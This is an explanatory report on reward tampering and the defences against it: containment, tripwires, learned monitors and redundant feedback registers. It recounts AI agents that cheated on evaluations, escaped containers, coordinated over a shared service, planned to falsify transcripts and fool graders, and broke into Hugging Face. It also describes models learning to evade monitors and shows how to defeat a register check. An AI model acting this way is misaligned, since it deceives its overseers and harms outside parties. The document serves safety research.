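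An agent that retrieves a published repair isn't tampering, and it may not even need to break in. In many of these cases, the agent used internet access or an unedited project history that its environment provided. Developers have found it hard to close such routes one at a time. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain commands for reaching the code-hosting site GitHub, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

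METR saw the problem again in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup.

METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Counting a cheated task as a failure lowers the estimate, and counting it as a success raises it. METR didn't regard the results as a robust measure of what the model could do.

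It isn't clear that more capable models cheat more. Rogero lists two comparisons in which they generally did, though one developer's models were an exception in each. In a third comparison, more capable models cheated less. Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement, because models that don't cheat on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions. Stronger models find fewer tasks too hard, but they also have more ways to cheat on the tasks they do find too hard.

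### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company's servers during a security evaluation. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use it to obtain a secret piece of text, called a flag, which it submits as proof of success. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing such work, because it wanted to measure the most they could do.

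According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, every agent worked in its own container, with controls that should have prevented direct contact with the internet. The agents were also supposed to work independently of one another. But they needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that supplied packages, and many agents shared it. They ended up using that service to communicate with one another and to reach the internet.

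The trouble had started in training two months earlier. In May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the shared service asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own. OpenAI had given the agents credentials to write to the service, so they didn't need to break in. Later in May, however, agents exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and in late June they took administrator control of the service. By then they were defeating security controls, not just using a badly set-up environment.

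A monitoring tool raised an alert at OpenAI on June 27. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but decided they didn't need to stop it. After the agents' heavy use brought the service down on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the flaw and removed the shared credentials. It restarted its security evaluations on July 7. By July 8, the agents had found a new way to leave messages on the rebuilt service. They used another unknown flaw to reach the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19. It concedes that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more critical, describing several signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

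OpenAI asked two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

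#### What the agents were after

Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever answered correctly in OpenAI's evaluations. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

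Wijk and colleagues found that the agents worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any task from public information about the benchmark. Submitting those flags would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to deceive this check, which OpenAI's scorer did not perform.

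The agents pursued three plans: swapping the target program for an easier version, falsifying the records of what they had done, and interfering with the grading itself. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these plans. Agents were looking there for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues judge that this was a more important motive than finding legitimate solutions, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had none.

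According to OpenAI's simpler account, the agents were looking online for solutions to their tasks. Stealing solutions would be gaming, while altering transcripts or the grading process to get a pass would be tampering. The outside account fits the sequence of events better, because agents that could already produce correct flags had little need to steal them. Both motives may still have been present, because different agents joined at different times and had different tasks.

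The two accounts also differ on whether the agents falsified any records. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence that they did in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. These transcripts showed a different command from the one the agent had run, or output that the command had not produced. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests of the method. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators.

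It is uncertain whether this effort would have produced any false scores. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on July 12, probably because something outside the evaluation shut them down. Wijk and colleagues think these agents had no chance to finish their plans and submit an answer.

The investigators' evidence has other limits. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. It and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six closely matched ones the investigators had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the investigators say they flagged any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment and spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The transcripts were far too long to read, so they relied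 heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, though that model had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out.

#### What training had rewarded

The events before July are more relevant to the feedback that trains an agent, because in those cases the reward reached the learning algorithm. When OpenAI reviewed old training runs, it found that both cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had increased over the runs that led to the research model.

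In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a flaw that gave it access to where the original was stored, copied the original and earned a positive reward. In another task, the instructions required a social media post to have a particular time, but the tools could not set one. The agent gained full control of the machine, changed the time and again received its reward.

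In both cases, the grader apparently scored the final result as designed, so neither is score tampering in the strict sense. But the agents had broken through a barrier, and training then made them more likely to do so again. OpenAI's systems found these cases by searching the models' recorded reasoning, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the counts. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the training runs, which were out of scope.

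### What developers changed in 2026

Anthropic disclosed its own security incidents on July 30. Its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during evaluations in which an outside company's test environment had been left connected to the internet. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, and one fictional target had the same name as a real one. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models did not have to break out of a container to reach the internet. Anthropic still faulted them for continuing to act as if they were in a simulation after the evidence suggested they were not.

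At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had moved its high-risk internal security evaluations to stronger isolation. It was also asking unreleased models to try to escape from its virtual machines so that it could fix the weaknesses they found. A new program watches for escape attempts, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic searched the transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, but these had not led to break-ins elsewhere.

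Anthropic also worked on the training environments. In April, it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as exploitable rewards, broken tasks and wrong settings, returning them to training only after repairing them. Over the summer, it paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks, and some remained paused at the end of August. These repairs address a cause that stronger containment doesn't, since an agent with a solvable task and a sound grader has less reason to look for a way out.

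OpenAI removed the package service from its research environment. It now requires untrusted code from its models to run in virtual machines and places two independent layers of network control around them, so that a single flaw should no longer open a path to the internet. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that agents can still reach. It also plans to have its own models attack the research environment regularly, because later changes may break a barrier that once worked.

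Most of these changes box the agents in the older sense, by keeping them away from the outside world and from one another, and do less to protect the grader. Better network controls would not have stopped agents from working out ExploitGym's flags, because the information they needed was already public. OpenAI does plan to reduce behaviour that exploits weaknesses in its graders, mainly through training and monitoring.

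OpenAI also reports that its agents are far less likely to attack outside systems, by a factor of more than 100 in some tests, when they run with the instructions and supporting software used in its products. It calls these experiments preliminary. Both companies' accounts of their new isolation are also self-reported. Wijk and colleagues could not assess whether OpenAI's repairs would work, because the terms of their investigation excluded the question.

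## Tripwires that detect tampering

Tripwires are a second line of defence, for routes to the feedback mechanism that the barriers leave open. Designers can plant a weakness that a well-behaved agent would leave alone, or monitor the working system for anything abnormal.

### Planted weaknesses

Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that designers introduce a few plausible vulnerabilities that an agent could exploit but would have no reason to if its goals were right. Because the designer knows where the weakness is and what exploiting it looks like, a simple program can watch for it. In REALab, for example, the designer could leave a spare register within easy reach and end the episode as soon as the agent moved it.

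An agent that learns by trial and error would need some reward for moving the spare register. Otherwise training wouldn't reinforce the behaviour, and the trap would catch only accidental moves. An agent that can work out what a register is for might move the spare one without having been rewarded for it.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built traps of this kind into text games for language models. In Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word, they put the answer in a hidden file and planted a bug that made the game accept shorter words and fill in the missing letters correctly. A program flagged any agent that opened the file or used the bug. Across 12 models and four kinds of trap, agents set off a trap in an average of 17.2% of runs, from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Most of these traps test for gaming rather than tampering.

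A model's behaviour with one trap did not predict its behaviour with another. GPT-5.4 mini never opened a hidden solution, but it used the planted bugs in 40% of runs. When agents played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, they often took several games to find the answer file, so a short test could have missed them using it. Once they had used the file, they almost always used it again.

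The flags record exactly what an agent did, but not why. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity and that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. Their instructions for the main comparison didn't say whether agents could read other files. But the behaviour recurred, and models sometimes acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before breaking them, which suggests that much of it was deliberate. When the researchers explicitly forbade hacking, the rates fell but did not reach zero.

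The task itself can also be the tripwire. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. In one task, a function has to count certain integers, and the right count for a given range is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, so an honest solution always fails and any pass is a sign of cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the software repair tasks in which one expected value had changed, but only 2.9% of the shorter programming tasks altered in the same way. Some models tampered with the tests by rewriting them, while others gamed them by writing code that recognised the test and returned whatever value it required.

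Even this tripwire can give a false alarm if an altered task turns out to be solvable. Zhong and colleagues therefore ran a known good solution and an empty change against each repair task, and discarded the task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the tasks in one version and 3.4% in the other. They also found that on repair tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could stop and report the problem to a person. The change was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1. A trap that leaves no honest way to finish may therefore overstate how often some agents would cheat elsewhere.

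Amodei and colleagues expected planted weaknesses to provide diagnostic information and perhaps reduce the risk, but not to solve the problem. A sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and avoid it while doing something less obvious. The designer would then see no alarm, just as with a well-behaved agent. Language models already have some of the ability needed to recognise a trap. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking. A trap also becomes easier to recognise once a model has been trained on a description of it.

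### Monitors that react to an anomaly

The simplest anomaly is an implausibly high score. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) suggest deactivating an AI if it scores much higher than expected, on the assumption that it has broken its confinement and is changing the reward directly. They describe a game-playing agent whose score rose rapidly after a series of seemingly random moves, even though it made no further progress in the game.

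A score limit catches only large-scale tampering. In one REALab task, an agent trained on secure feedback earned 14.8 per episode on average. Suppose the designer stops any episode in which the observed total passes 30. If an agent earns 14.8 and also pushes a block 20 units for a single reading, its total reaches 34.8 and the episode is stopped. If it instead moves the base block 0.1 units and collects 100 readings, it gains 10 and finishes at 24.8, below the limit.

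Amodei and colleagues point out a related weakness in capping an agent's reward. A cap removes the gain from extreme scores, but it doesn't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing a mess, because that earns no more than a clean office would. A tripwire set off by high scores wouldn't catch that robot either, and it may stop an agent that has legitimately found a better way to do the task. It is safer to combine a score check with other evidence, as METR did by also having a model read the transcripts.

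Babcock and colleagues distinguish between technical and semantic tripwires. A technical tripwire monitors how a program runs, without interpreting the AI's thoughts. It might detect that the AI has modified its own code, or that code is running somewhere it should not. A semantic tripwire examines the AI's thoughts or plans, for example to find signs that it intends to deceive its developers. In 2017 they considered it too early to design semantic tripwires, because nobody knew what algorithms advanced AI would use. Developers can now search the written reasoning of language models, as OpenAI did when it reviewed its old training runs. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity.

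The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* divides tripwires differently. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a summary written for an online reading group, they can test an AI's behaviour, ability or content. For feedback, a behaviour test might watch for the agent tampering with the register, an ability test might check whether it has become good enough at hacking to reach the grader, and a content test might search its plans for an intention to do so. An ability test can warn the designer before any tampering happens, but it will also go off for agents that would never have used the ability.

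A tripwire needs protection too, because an agent that can reach it may switch it off. Babcock and colleagues recommend placing detection systems in the outer layers of a box, behind barriers that keep the AI from disabling them or learning how they work. Tripwires also make the barriers more useful, because without an alarm an agent can keep probing a barrier and build on what it learns. Suppose that finding a flaw takes 50 attempts, each with an independent 10% chance of setting off an alarm. The agent then gets through unnoticed with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

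Keeping a tripwire secret can conflict with ordinary development. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a language model for command-line work, describes training environments that block forbidden operations and notify the agent when they do. The message lets an honest agent carry on with its task, but it also shows any agent one of the limits.

### False alarms

If tampering is rare, a detector that looks accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent tampers in 100 of 100,000 episodes, and a detector catches 95% of the tampering but wrongly flags 2% of the honest episodes. It would correctly flag 95 episodes and wrongly flag 1,998.

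| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, or about one in 22. At ten minutes each, a person would need nearly 350 hours to examine them all. If the agent instead cheated in 30% of episodes, roughly o3's rate on METR's AI research tasks, the same detector would raise 28,500 true alarms and 1,400 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be real.

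The designer can make the detector less sensitive, which reduces false alarms but misses more tampering. If a stricter setting flags 0.1% of honest episodes but catches only 60% of the tampering, it raises about 100 false alarms and 60 true ones, and misses 40 cases. The designer can instead run a second detector on the episodes that the first one flagged. If the second has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent, about 90 true alarms and 40 false ones remain. The second detector would help much less if both flagged the same honest behaviour as tampering.

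Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may ignore or disable a tripwire that seems to give false alarms, with disastrous results if a later alarm is real. Ignoring alarms could look reasonable, since someone who had dismissed 20 in a row might well have been right every time. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a similar pattern in accident research, where a good safety record makes an organisation complacent and its staff gradually depart from written procedures. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and let the run continue. About two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face.

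An automatic stop avoids this decision and acts faster. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of automated stock trading, which can go from apparently normal to catastrophic before its operators notice a problem. False alarms also matter less when nobody has to investigate them. Stopping 2% of honest episodes early in a simulation wastes little, but a deployed assistant that shut down in 2% of its conversations would annoy its users.

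### The detector experiment in REALab

Uesato and colleagues tested what happens when an agent trains against a learned tampering detector. They used REALab's Unlock Door task, where small apples are worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The agent unlocks the door by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small apples first, then unlock the door and take the large one.

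The detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples of tampering and honest behaviour, taken from agents trained on ordinary rewards and agents trained on secure feedback. At each point in an episode, it estimated the probability that the agent was tampering. The researchers then trained a new agent on ordinary rewards, minus a penalty that grew with this probability. If the probability rose above 0.5, the episode ended. Otherwise the agent might have cancelled out the penalty by continuing to tamper, since the penalty was part of the reward.

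The detector looked excellent before it was used in training. On a held-out agent, whose behaviour had not been among the examples, it caught every episode in which the agent tampered. It flagged 98% of all the agent's episodes, which may include some false alarms.

The results were very different once an agent had trained against it:

| Feedback during training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
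|---|---|---|
| Rewards through registers | 78% | 1.0 |
| Rewards through registers, with detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |
| Secure feedback, with detector | 2% | 14.4 |

With the detector in place, the agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of all episodes it did so without the detector stopping it. It almost entirely neglected the apples. The tampering rate without the detector was 78%, but repeated runs of the ordinary reward-trained agent differed by about 20 percentage points, so the rise doesn't show that the detector made tampering more common. The detector did make the agent learn to tamper later in training.

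The agent trained against the detector had found a new way to tamper. An ordinary reward-trained agent moves one block to where it wants it, but this agent spun between the two blocks of a register and moved each a little at a time. This also helps explain why the earlier check was misleading. The held-out agent had learned under the same conditions as the agents that supplied the examples, and nothing in its training had rewarded it for tampering in ways the detector would miss.

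The detector worked better when the agent had nothing to gain from moving the registers. For agents trained on secure feedback, it reduced tampering from 6% to 2%, and their returns stayed high. It ended no episodes for the agent trained on secure feedback, so it wasn't flagging ordinary apple-gathering as tampering. A penalty can evidently teach an agent to avoid bumping into registers when nothing else in its training rewards moving them.

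### When tampering pays despite the detector

Tampering in REALab raised an agent's reward so much that the agent could be caught most of the time and still earn more than by honest work. Uesato and colleagues put the returns of ordinary reward-trained agents at roughly 300 times those of the agent with secure feedback. Suppose that an honest episode earns a reward of 1, undetected tampering earns 300 and detected tampering earns 0. If *p* is the chance that tampering goes undetected, its average reward is 300*p*, so it earns more than honest work if it goes undetected more than once in 300 attempts.

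A detector that catches 99% of attempts would not be good enough, because tampering would still earn an average of 3, three times as much as the task. In the experiment, about 55% of tampering episodes (46 of every 84) escaped the detector. At that rate, tampering would earn an average of 164 with the same invented payoffs.

A heavier penalty might seem to solve the problem. If getting caught costs *c*, tampering stops paying when

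300*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* < 1.

A penalty just above 2 is enough at *p* = 1%, but at *p* = 55% it has to exceed about 360, which makes false alarms a serious problem. If the detector flags 2% of honest episodes, a penalty of 360 reduces the average payoff of honest work from 1 to about −6. The agent would then do better by avoiding anything that resembled tampering, and that might mean not doing its task.

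Reducing the gain from tampering also helps. If a cap on the reward limited undetected tampering to 3 times the honest return, an agent would profit only if it escaped detection in more than a third of its attempts. An agent that escaped 55% of the time would still profit, but the detector would no longer have to be nearly perfect.

### Language models trained against a monitor

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a comparable experiment on a small language model, Qwen3-4B. The model wrote programs and earned 3 points if they passed the tests, plus half a point if the code compiled. It could also pass by replacing the function that ran the tests, which is tampering. Without a monitor, every training run on the standard set of problems ended with the model cheating.

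The researchers penalised the model whenever a monitor flagged its answer. One monitor was a probe and the other was a judge, a larger language model that read the answers. Most runs still ended in cheating. When trained against the judge, the model increasingly presented its cheating as ordinary work. The share of cheating answers with blocks of explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%. When trained against the probe, the model first produced cheating answers that the probe already misjudged. Later its internal activity also changed, so the probe gave the same text a lower score than before.

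A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would suppress cheating. Wong and colleagues showed this by simulating monitors that had the correct label for every answer but gave the wrong verdict on a random 10% or 30% of them. These simulated monitors suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors that had seemed at least as accurate. The model couldn't learn to exploit the simulated monitors' errors because they had no pattern.

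Under the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, cheating earned an expected 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25. These figures fit a penalty of 3 points for each flagged answer:

- A cheating answer earns 3.5, and the monitor flags it 90% of the time, so it averages 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.
- An honest attempt solves the problem about 35% of the time, and the monitor wrongly flags it 10% of the time, so it averages 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

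On these numbers, honest work scores higher on average as long as the monitor catches more than 75% of the cheating. That is far easier than catching 299 attempts out of 300, because a cheating program can't score above full marks. But if the model learns to evade the monitor so well that the monitor catches only half the cheating, a cheating answer averages 2 points, which is more than honest work earns.

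Easier problems can shift the balance toward honesty. If the model could solve 60% of its problems honestly, an honest attempt would also average 2 points. In the experiment, only 60% of unmonitored runs on an easier set of problems ended in cheating.

Other results show that a training penalty can work. *HACKTRACE* (2026) presents a detector that scores code as a language model generates it. During extended training with a penalty based on this detector, the model cheated in 0.0% of its attempts and passed honestly in 21.3%. With a penalty based on a different type of detector, the model cheated in 50.9%. But when the researchers halved the penalty's strength, HACKTRACE did worse than the other detector.

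A simple detector based on word frequencies failed in the same study. At first it rated a cheating answer as more suspicious than an honest one about 96% of the time, but by step 240 of training this had fallen to 14%. By then the model had mostly stopped writing comments in its cheating programs, and cheating had returned to 46% of the training answers that passed.

These experiments used small models and forms of cheating the researchers already knew about. A larger model might find more ways around a monitor, and developers would have more trouble measuring evasion if they didn't know what to look for. Wong and colleagues found that none of their methods fully prevented cheating without reducing performance.

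### Penalising the agent or deciding whether to deploy it

Uesato and colleagues point out that a designer can use a tampering detector only to decide whether to deploy an agent, without letting it affect training. The agent trained against their detector would probably have failed such a test. It tampered in 84% of episodes and escaped detection in 46%, so the detector stopped it in 38%. If episodes are independent, the chance of no alarm in 20 of them is less than one in 10,000. One confirmed case of tampering is reason enough not to deploy the agent, so the test doesn't need to catch every case.

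They worry that a training penalty gives the agent an incentive to exploit any loophole in the detector. A detector that missed nothing would be enough to prevent tampering, but one reliable way to evade detection could undo the benefit. With a deployment test, they worry that an agent whose tampering is detectable early in training could later learn to evade the detector. The designers would see the alarms stop and might conclude that the tampering had stopped too.

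This could happen even if the agent never receives a penalty, because the designers choose which agents to keep. Suppose that out of 100 training runs, 10 produce honest agents, 85 produce agents whose tampering the detector catches, and 5 produce agents whose tampering it misses. Of the 15 agents that pass the test, a third tamper. That is much better than the 90% that would tamper without a test, but passing doesn't show that an agent is honest. If the designers also adjust their training method until the alarms stop, the detector influences training through their decisions.

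Developers can instead drop flagged episodes from the training data. The agent is then neither rewarded nor penalized for tampering that the detector catches. *IQuest-Q1* describes dropping confirmed cases of cheating and flagging suspicious ones for review. When Wong and colleagues dropped answers flagged by the probe, the model no longer learned to evade the probe by changing its internal activity. It still learned to cheat in ways that the probe had misjudged from the start. Dropping answers flagged by the judge brought no benefit.

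Another precaution is to keep one detector out of training and use it only for the final test. In the *HACKTRACE* study, the word-frequency detector failed, but the HACKTRACE detector, which had not been used in that training, still flagged 96% of the cheating answers. Wong and colleagues had less success with three judges that the model had never trained against. The accuracy of these judges fell by 30% to 34%, compared with 43% for the judge used in training. All three were language models with the same instructions as the training judge, so they may have been open to the same tricks. A probe or a technical tripwire might be better for checking an agent that has trained against a judge.

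An alarm also leaves the designer with an agent that tampers. *Superintelligence 13* says that tripwires in general seem to stall a dangerous system without providing a way to use it safely. If the designer stops one run and closes the route it used, the next agent may just find another, as happened when OpenAI rebuilt its package service. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining detection with a learning method that doesn't reinforce undetected tampering, such as decoupled approval. One version of decoupled approval reduced tampering on the Unlock Door task to 6% without any detector.

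## Checking several copies of the feedback against each other

A learned detector has to recognise tampering from the agent's behaviour, so it can miss methods absent from its training examples. A cross-register check instead compares feedback values stored in different places. Kumar and colleagues suggest this for REALab in a single phrase, as feedback providers "checking different registers for tampering", and report no experiment on it. The design that follows is invented for illustration.

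### Three registers and an alarm

Suppose a feedback provider writes every reward to three registers, A, B and C, in different parts of the room. The learning algorithm reads all three and learns from the median. Before writing the next reward, the provider also reads the registers and raises an alarm if the largest and smallest readings differ by more than 10. The check needs some tolerance because REALab's simulated physics adds small variations. Uesato and colleagues used the same threshold of 10, but this example applies it to the difference between registers.

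Suppose the true reward is 1, so that all three registers should read 1:

| What the agent does | Readings of A, B and C | Median | Spread | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the registers alone | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Shifts C by 20 | 1, 1, 21 | 1 | 20 | Yes |
| Shifts B and C by 20 | 1, 21, 21 | 21 | 20 | Yes |
| Shifts B and C by 10 | 1, 11, 11 | 11 | 10 | No |
| Shifts all three by 20 | 21, 21, 21 | 21 | 0 | No |
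| Shifts all three by 5 | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 0 | No |

An agent gains nothing by shifting only C, because the median is still correct. If the algorithm learned from the average instead, shifting C by 20 would raise the reward from 1 to about 7.7. When the agent shifts both B and C by 20, the median is wrong, but the alarm still sounds, so the designer can discard the reading or end the episode. The check fails completely when all three registers shift by the same amount, however large.

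An agent can reach that state without ever setting off the alarm. Suppose it drags the base block of one register at a time, so that each shift lasts, and moves it by 8 units:

| Move | Readings of A, B and C | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shift A | 9, 1, 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Shift B | 9, 9, 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Shift C | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Shift A again | 17, 9, 9 | 9 | 8 |
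| Shift B again | 17, 17, 9 | 17 | 8 |

The agent can repeat this for the rest of the episode without the spread ever passing 8. The agent that Uesato and colleagues trained against a learned detector similarly moved each block a little at a time. With a tolerance of 1 instead of 10, the agent would need many more moves to gain as much, but the simulation's own noise might cause false alarms. A limit on the readings would help more. No single reward in the Unlock Door task should be above 10, so the limit would reject a median of 17, although a median of 9 would still pass.

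With more registers, an honest agent is also more likely to disturb one by accident. If it disturbed each of three registers independently in 6% of episodes, the rate for REALab's agent with secure feedback, at least one would be off in about 17% of episodes (1 − 0.94³). The median would usually still be right, so discarding one odd reading would do little harm, but ending the episode whenever a reading was off would often interrupt an honest agent's work.

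The alarm also has to be sent through a register, because REALab has no other channel. For a learned detector, Kumar and colleagues suggest adding a register that tells the agent to end the episode. Suppose the provider writes 0 to this register for "continue" and 1 for "stop". If the agent has dragged the base block to 1, "stop" reads as 1 − 1 = 0, and the episode continues. The designer can make this tampering harder by ending the episode whenever the register reads anything other than 0, allowing for noise. If the agent moved the base block in advance, "continue" would then read as −1 and end the episode immediately, so the agent would have to move the block just as the alarm went off.

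For the same reason, it matters where the median is computed. If the provider computed it and wrote the result to a fourth register for the learner, the agent could leave A, B and C alone and alter only the fourth.

Comparing three copies of the reward also can't catch an error in what the provider wrote, because all three copies contain it. If the agent raises the value in the score register by 20, the provider computes a reward that is 20 too high and writes it to all three reward registers. When the correct reward is 1, all three hold 21. To catch this, the designer would need several score registers as well, and the provider would have to compare them before computing the reward.

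### When the true reward can be recovered

The number of copies needed depends on how many can be wrong. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues proved that unrestricted corruption can leave any agent with at least half the worst possible regret. Their proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image. A state with a true reward of 0.8 in one world has a true reward of 0.2 in the other, and the corruption function differs so that the agent observes the same rewards in both.

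Because it reads the same numbers, the agent behaves the same way in both worlds, and its true rewards from the two add up to *t* over *t* steps. Suppose that in the original world the best possible behaviour earns *M* and the worst earns *m*. In the mirror world, the best possible behaviour earns *t* − *m*. The agent's regrets in the two worlds therefore add up to

*M* + (*t* − *m*) − *t* = *M* − *m*.

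At least one of these regrets must be half or more of *M* − *m*, the regret of the worst possible agent.

An agent with many reports on each state faces the same difficulty. Unless something limits the corruption, the agent cannot tell whether the reports are all right or all wrong in a consistent way. For example, if three registers all read 21, that value could be correct, or all three could be wrong.

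Limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough by itself. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases with as few as two corrupt states in which an ordinary reward-maximising agent did almost as badly as possible, as did an agent that treated its readings only as evidence and tried to maximise the true reward. With 100 states that might be corrupt, either agent can lose 0.99 of a possible reward of 1 per step in the long run. This happens because the agent gets a reading of each state's reward only from that state, so nothing contradicts a high reading from a corrupt one.

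They therefore considered agents that can learn about one state while in another, an arrangement they call decoupled reinforcement learning. A robot in the kitchen might ask a person whether standing in the shower is any use. The short circuit in the shower spoils what the robot hears there, but not what it hears in the kitchen. Let *q* be the largest number of states that can be corrupt, leaving aside any states known to be safe. An agent can learn the true reward of every state if each state meets at least one of these conditions:

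- The agent can observe the state's reward from at least one safe state.
- The agent can observe it from more than 2*q* states.

A report from a safe state is always right. At most *q* reports can be wrong, so if there are more than 2*q*, at least *q* + 1 are right and agree, and a majority vote gives the true reward. The theorem also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, since it has to collect the reports.

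In a small case, the robot's rewards are either 0 or 1, no state is known to be safe and at most one is corrupt (*q* = 1). The robot wants to know the true reward for showering:

| Reports on showering | What the true reward could be |
|---|---|
| Shower: 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Shower: 1, kitchen: 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Shower: 1, kitchen: 0, hall: 0 | 0 |
| Shower: 1, kitchen: 1 | 1 |

With three reports, the robot can rule out a true reward of 1, because that would require both the kitchen and the hall to be corrupt. Two reports are enough if they agree, but it takes three to guarantee an answer. If two states could be corrupt, the shower and the hall might both wrongly report 1 while the kitchen reported correctly, so the robot would need five reports. In either case, one report from a laboratory known to be safe would be enough.

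Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected number of steps, but their upper bound is very loose because the proof uses an agent that moves at random. With 5 states, 4 actions and an average of 2 steps to get between any two states, the bound is 256,000 steps. Once the agent knows the true rewards, its average regret per step falls towards zero.

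Ordinary reinforcement learning provides only one report on each state, so without safe states it meets the condition only when *q* = 0. An agent that learns by watching a person act may also get too few reports, because an action mainly gives information about the states it could soon lead to. An agent in almost any state can hear stories about almost any other, and it can receive careful human evaluations in a safe laboratory. Everitt and colleagues think both stories and these evaluations could meet the theorem's conditions under reasonably realistic assumptions.

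For agents with only one report per state, they propose quantilisation, which means choosing at random among states with a high observed reward instead of always taking the highest. If corrupt states are rare and good ones are common, the agent will probably choose a good one. Where it can move freely and stay wherever it likes, its average regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(*q*/*N*))²,

where *N* is the number of states. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06, but at 10% it is already about 0.53. Quantilisation doesn't reveal which readings are wrong.

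Under the majority rule, three registers can tolerate one arbitrary error, and five can tolerate two. Detecting an error requires only one correct register, provided that the others differ from it by more than the tolerance, but the disagreement doesn't show which reading is correct.

The theorem assumes that *q* is a fixed limit, which is hard to justify when the agent gains from tampering. An agent that can move one register can probably move another. Moving a base block also corrupts many states, because the shift carries over into every later one. Everitt and colleagues considered their limit natural for faulty sensors, where the error depends on where the agent is. They thought irrational or mistaken human judgements probably needed different assumptions.

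A learner could also give some copies more weight than others. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that treats feedback as evidence about the intended reward and ignores any source known to be untrustworthy. The designer has to specify how each source relates to the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and so cannot learn the relation from data. If the designer wrongly marks register B as reliable, the agent will rely on B however often its value differs from the others.

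### Whether the copies fail independently

People who argue for keeping several copies usually assume that the copies fail independently. If each of three copies is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are wrong at once only about 0.03% of the time. If every failure affects all three, they are all wrong 1% of the time, and the extra copies bring no benefit.

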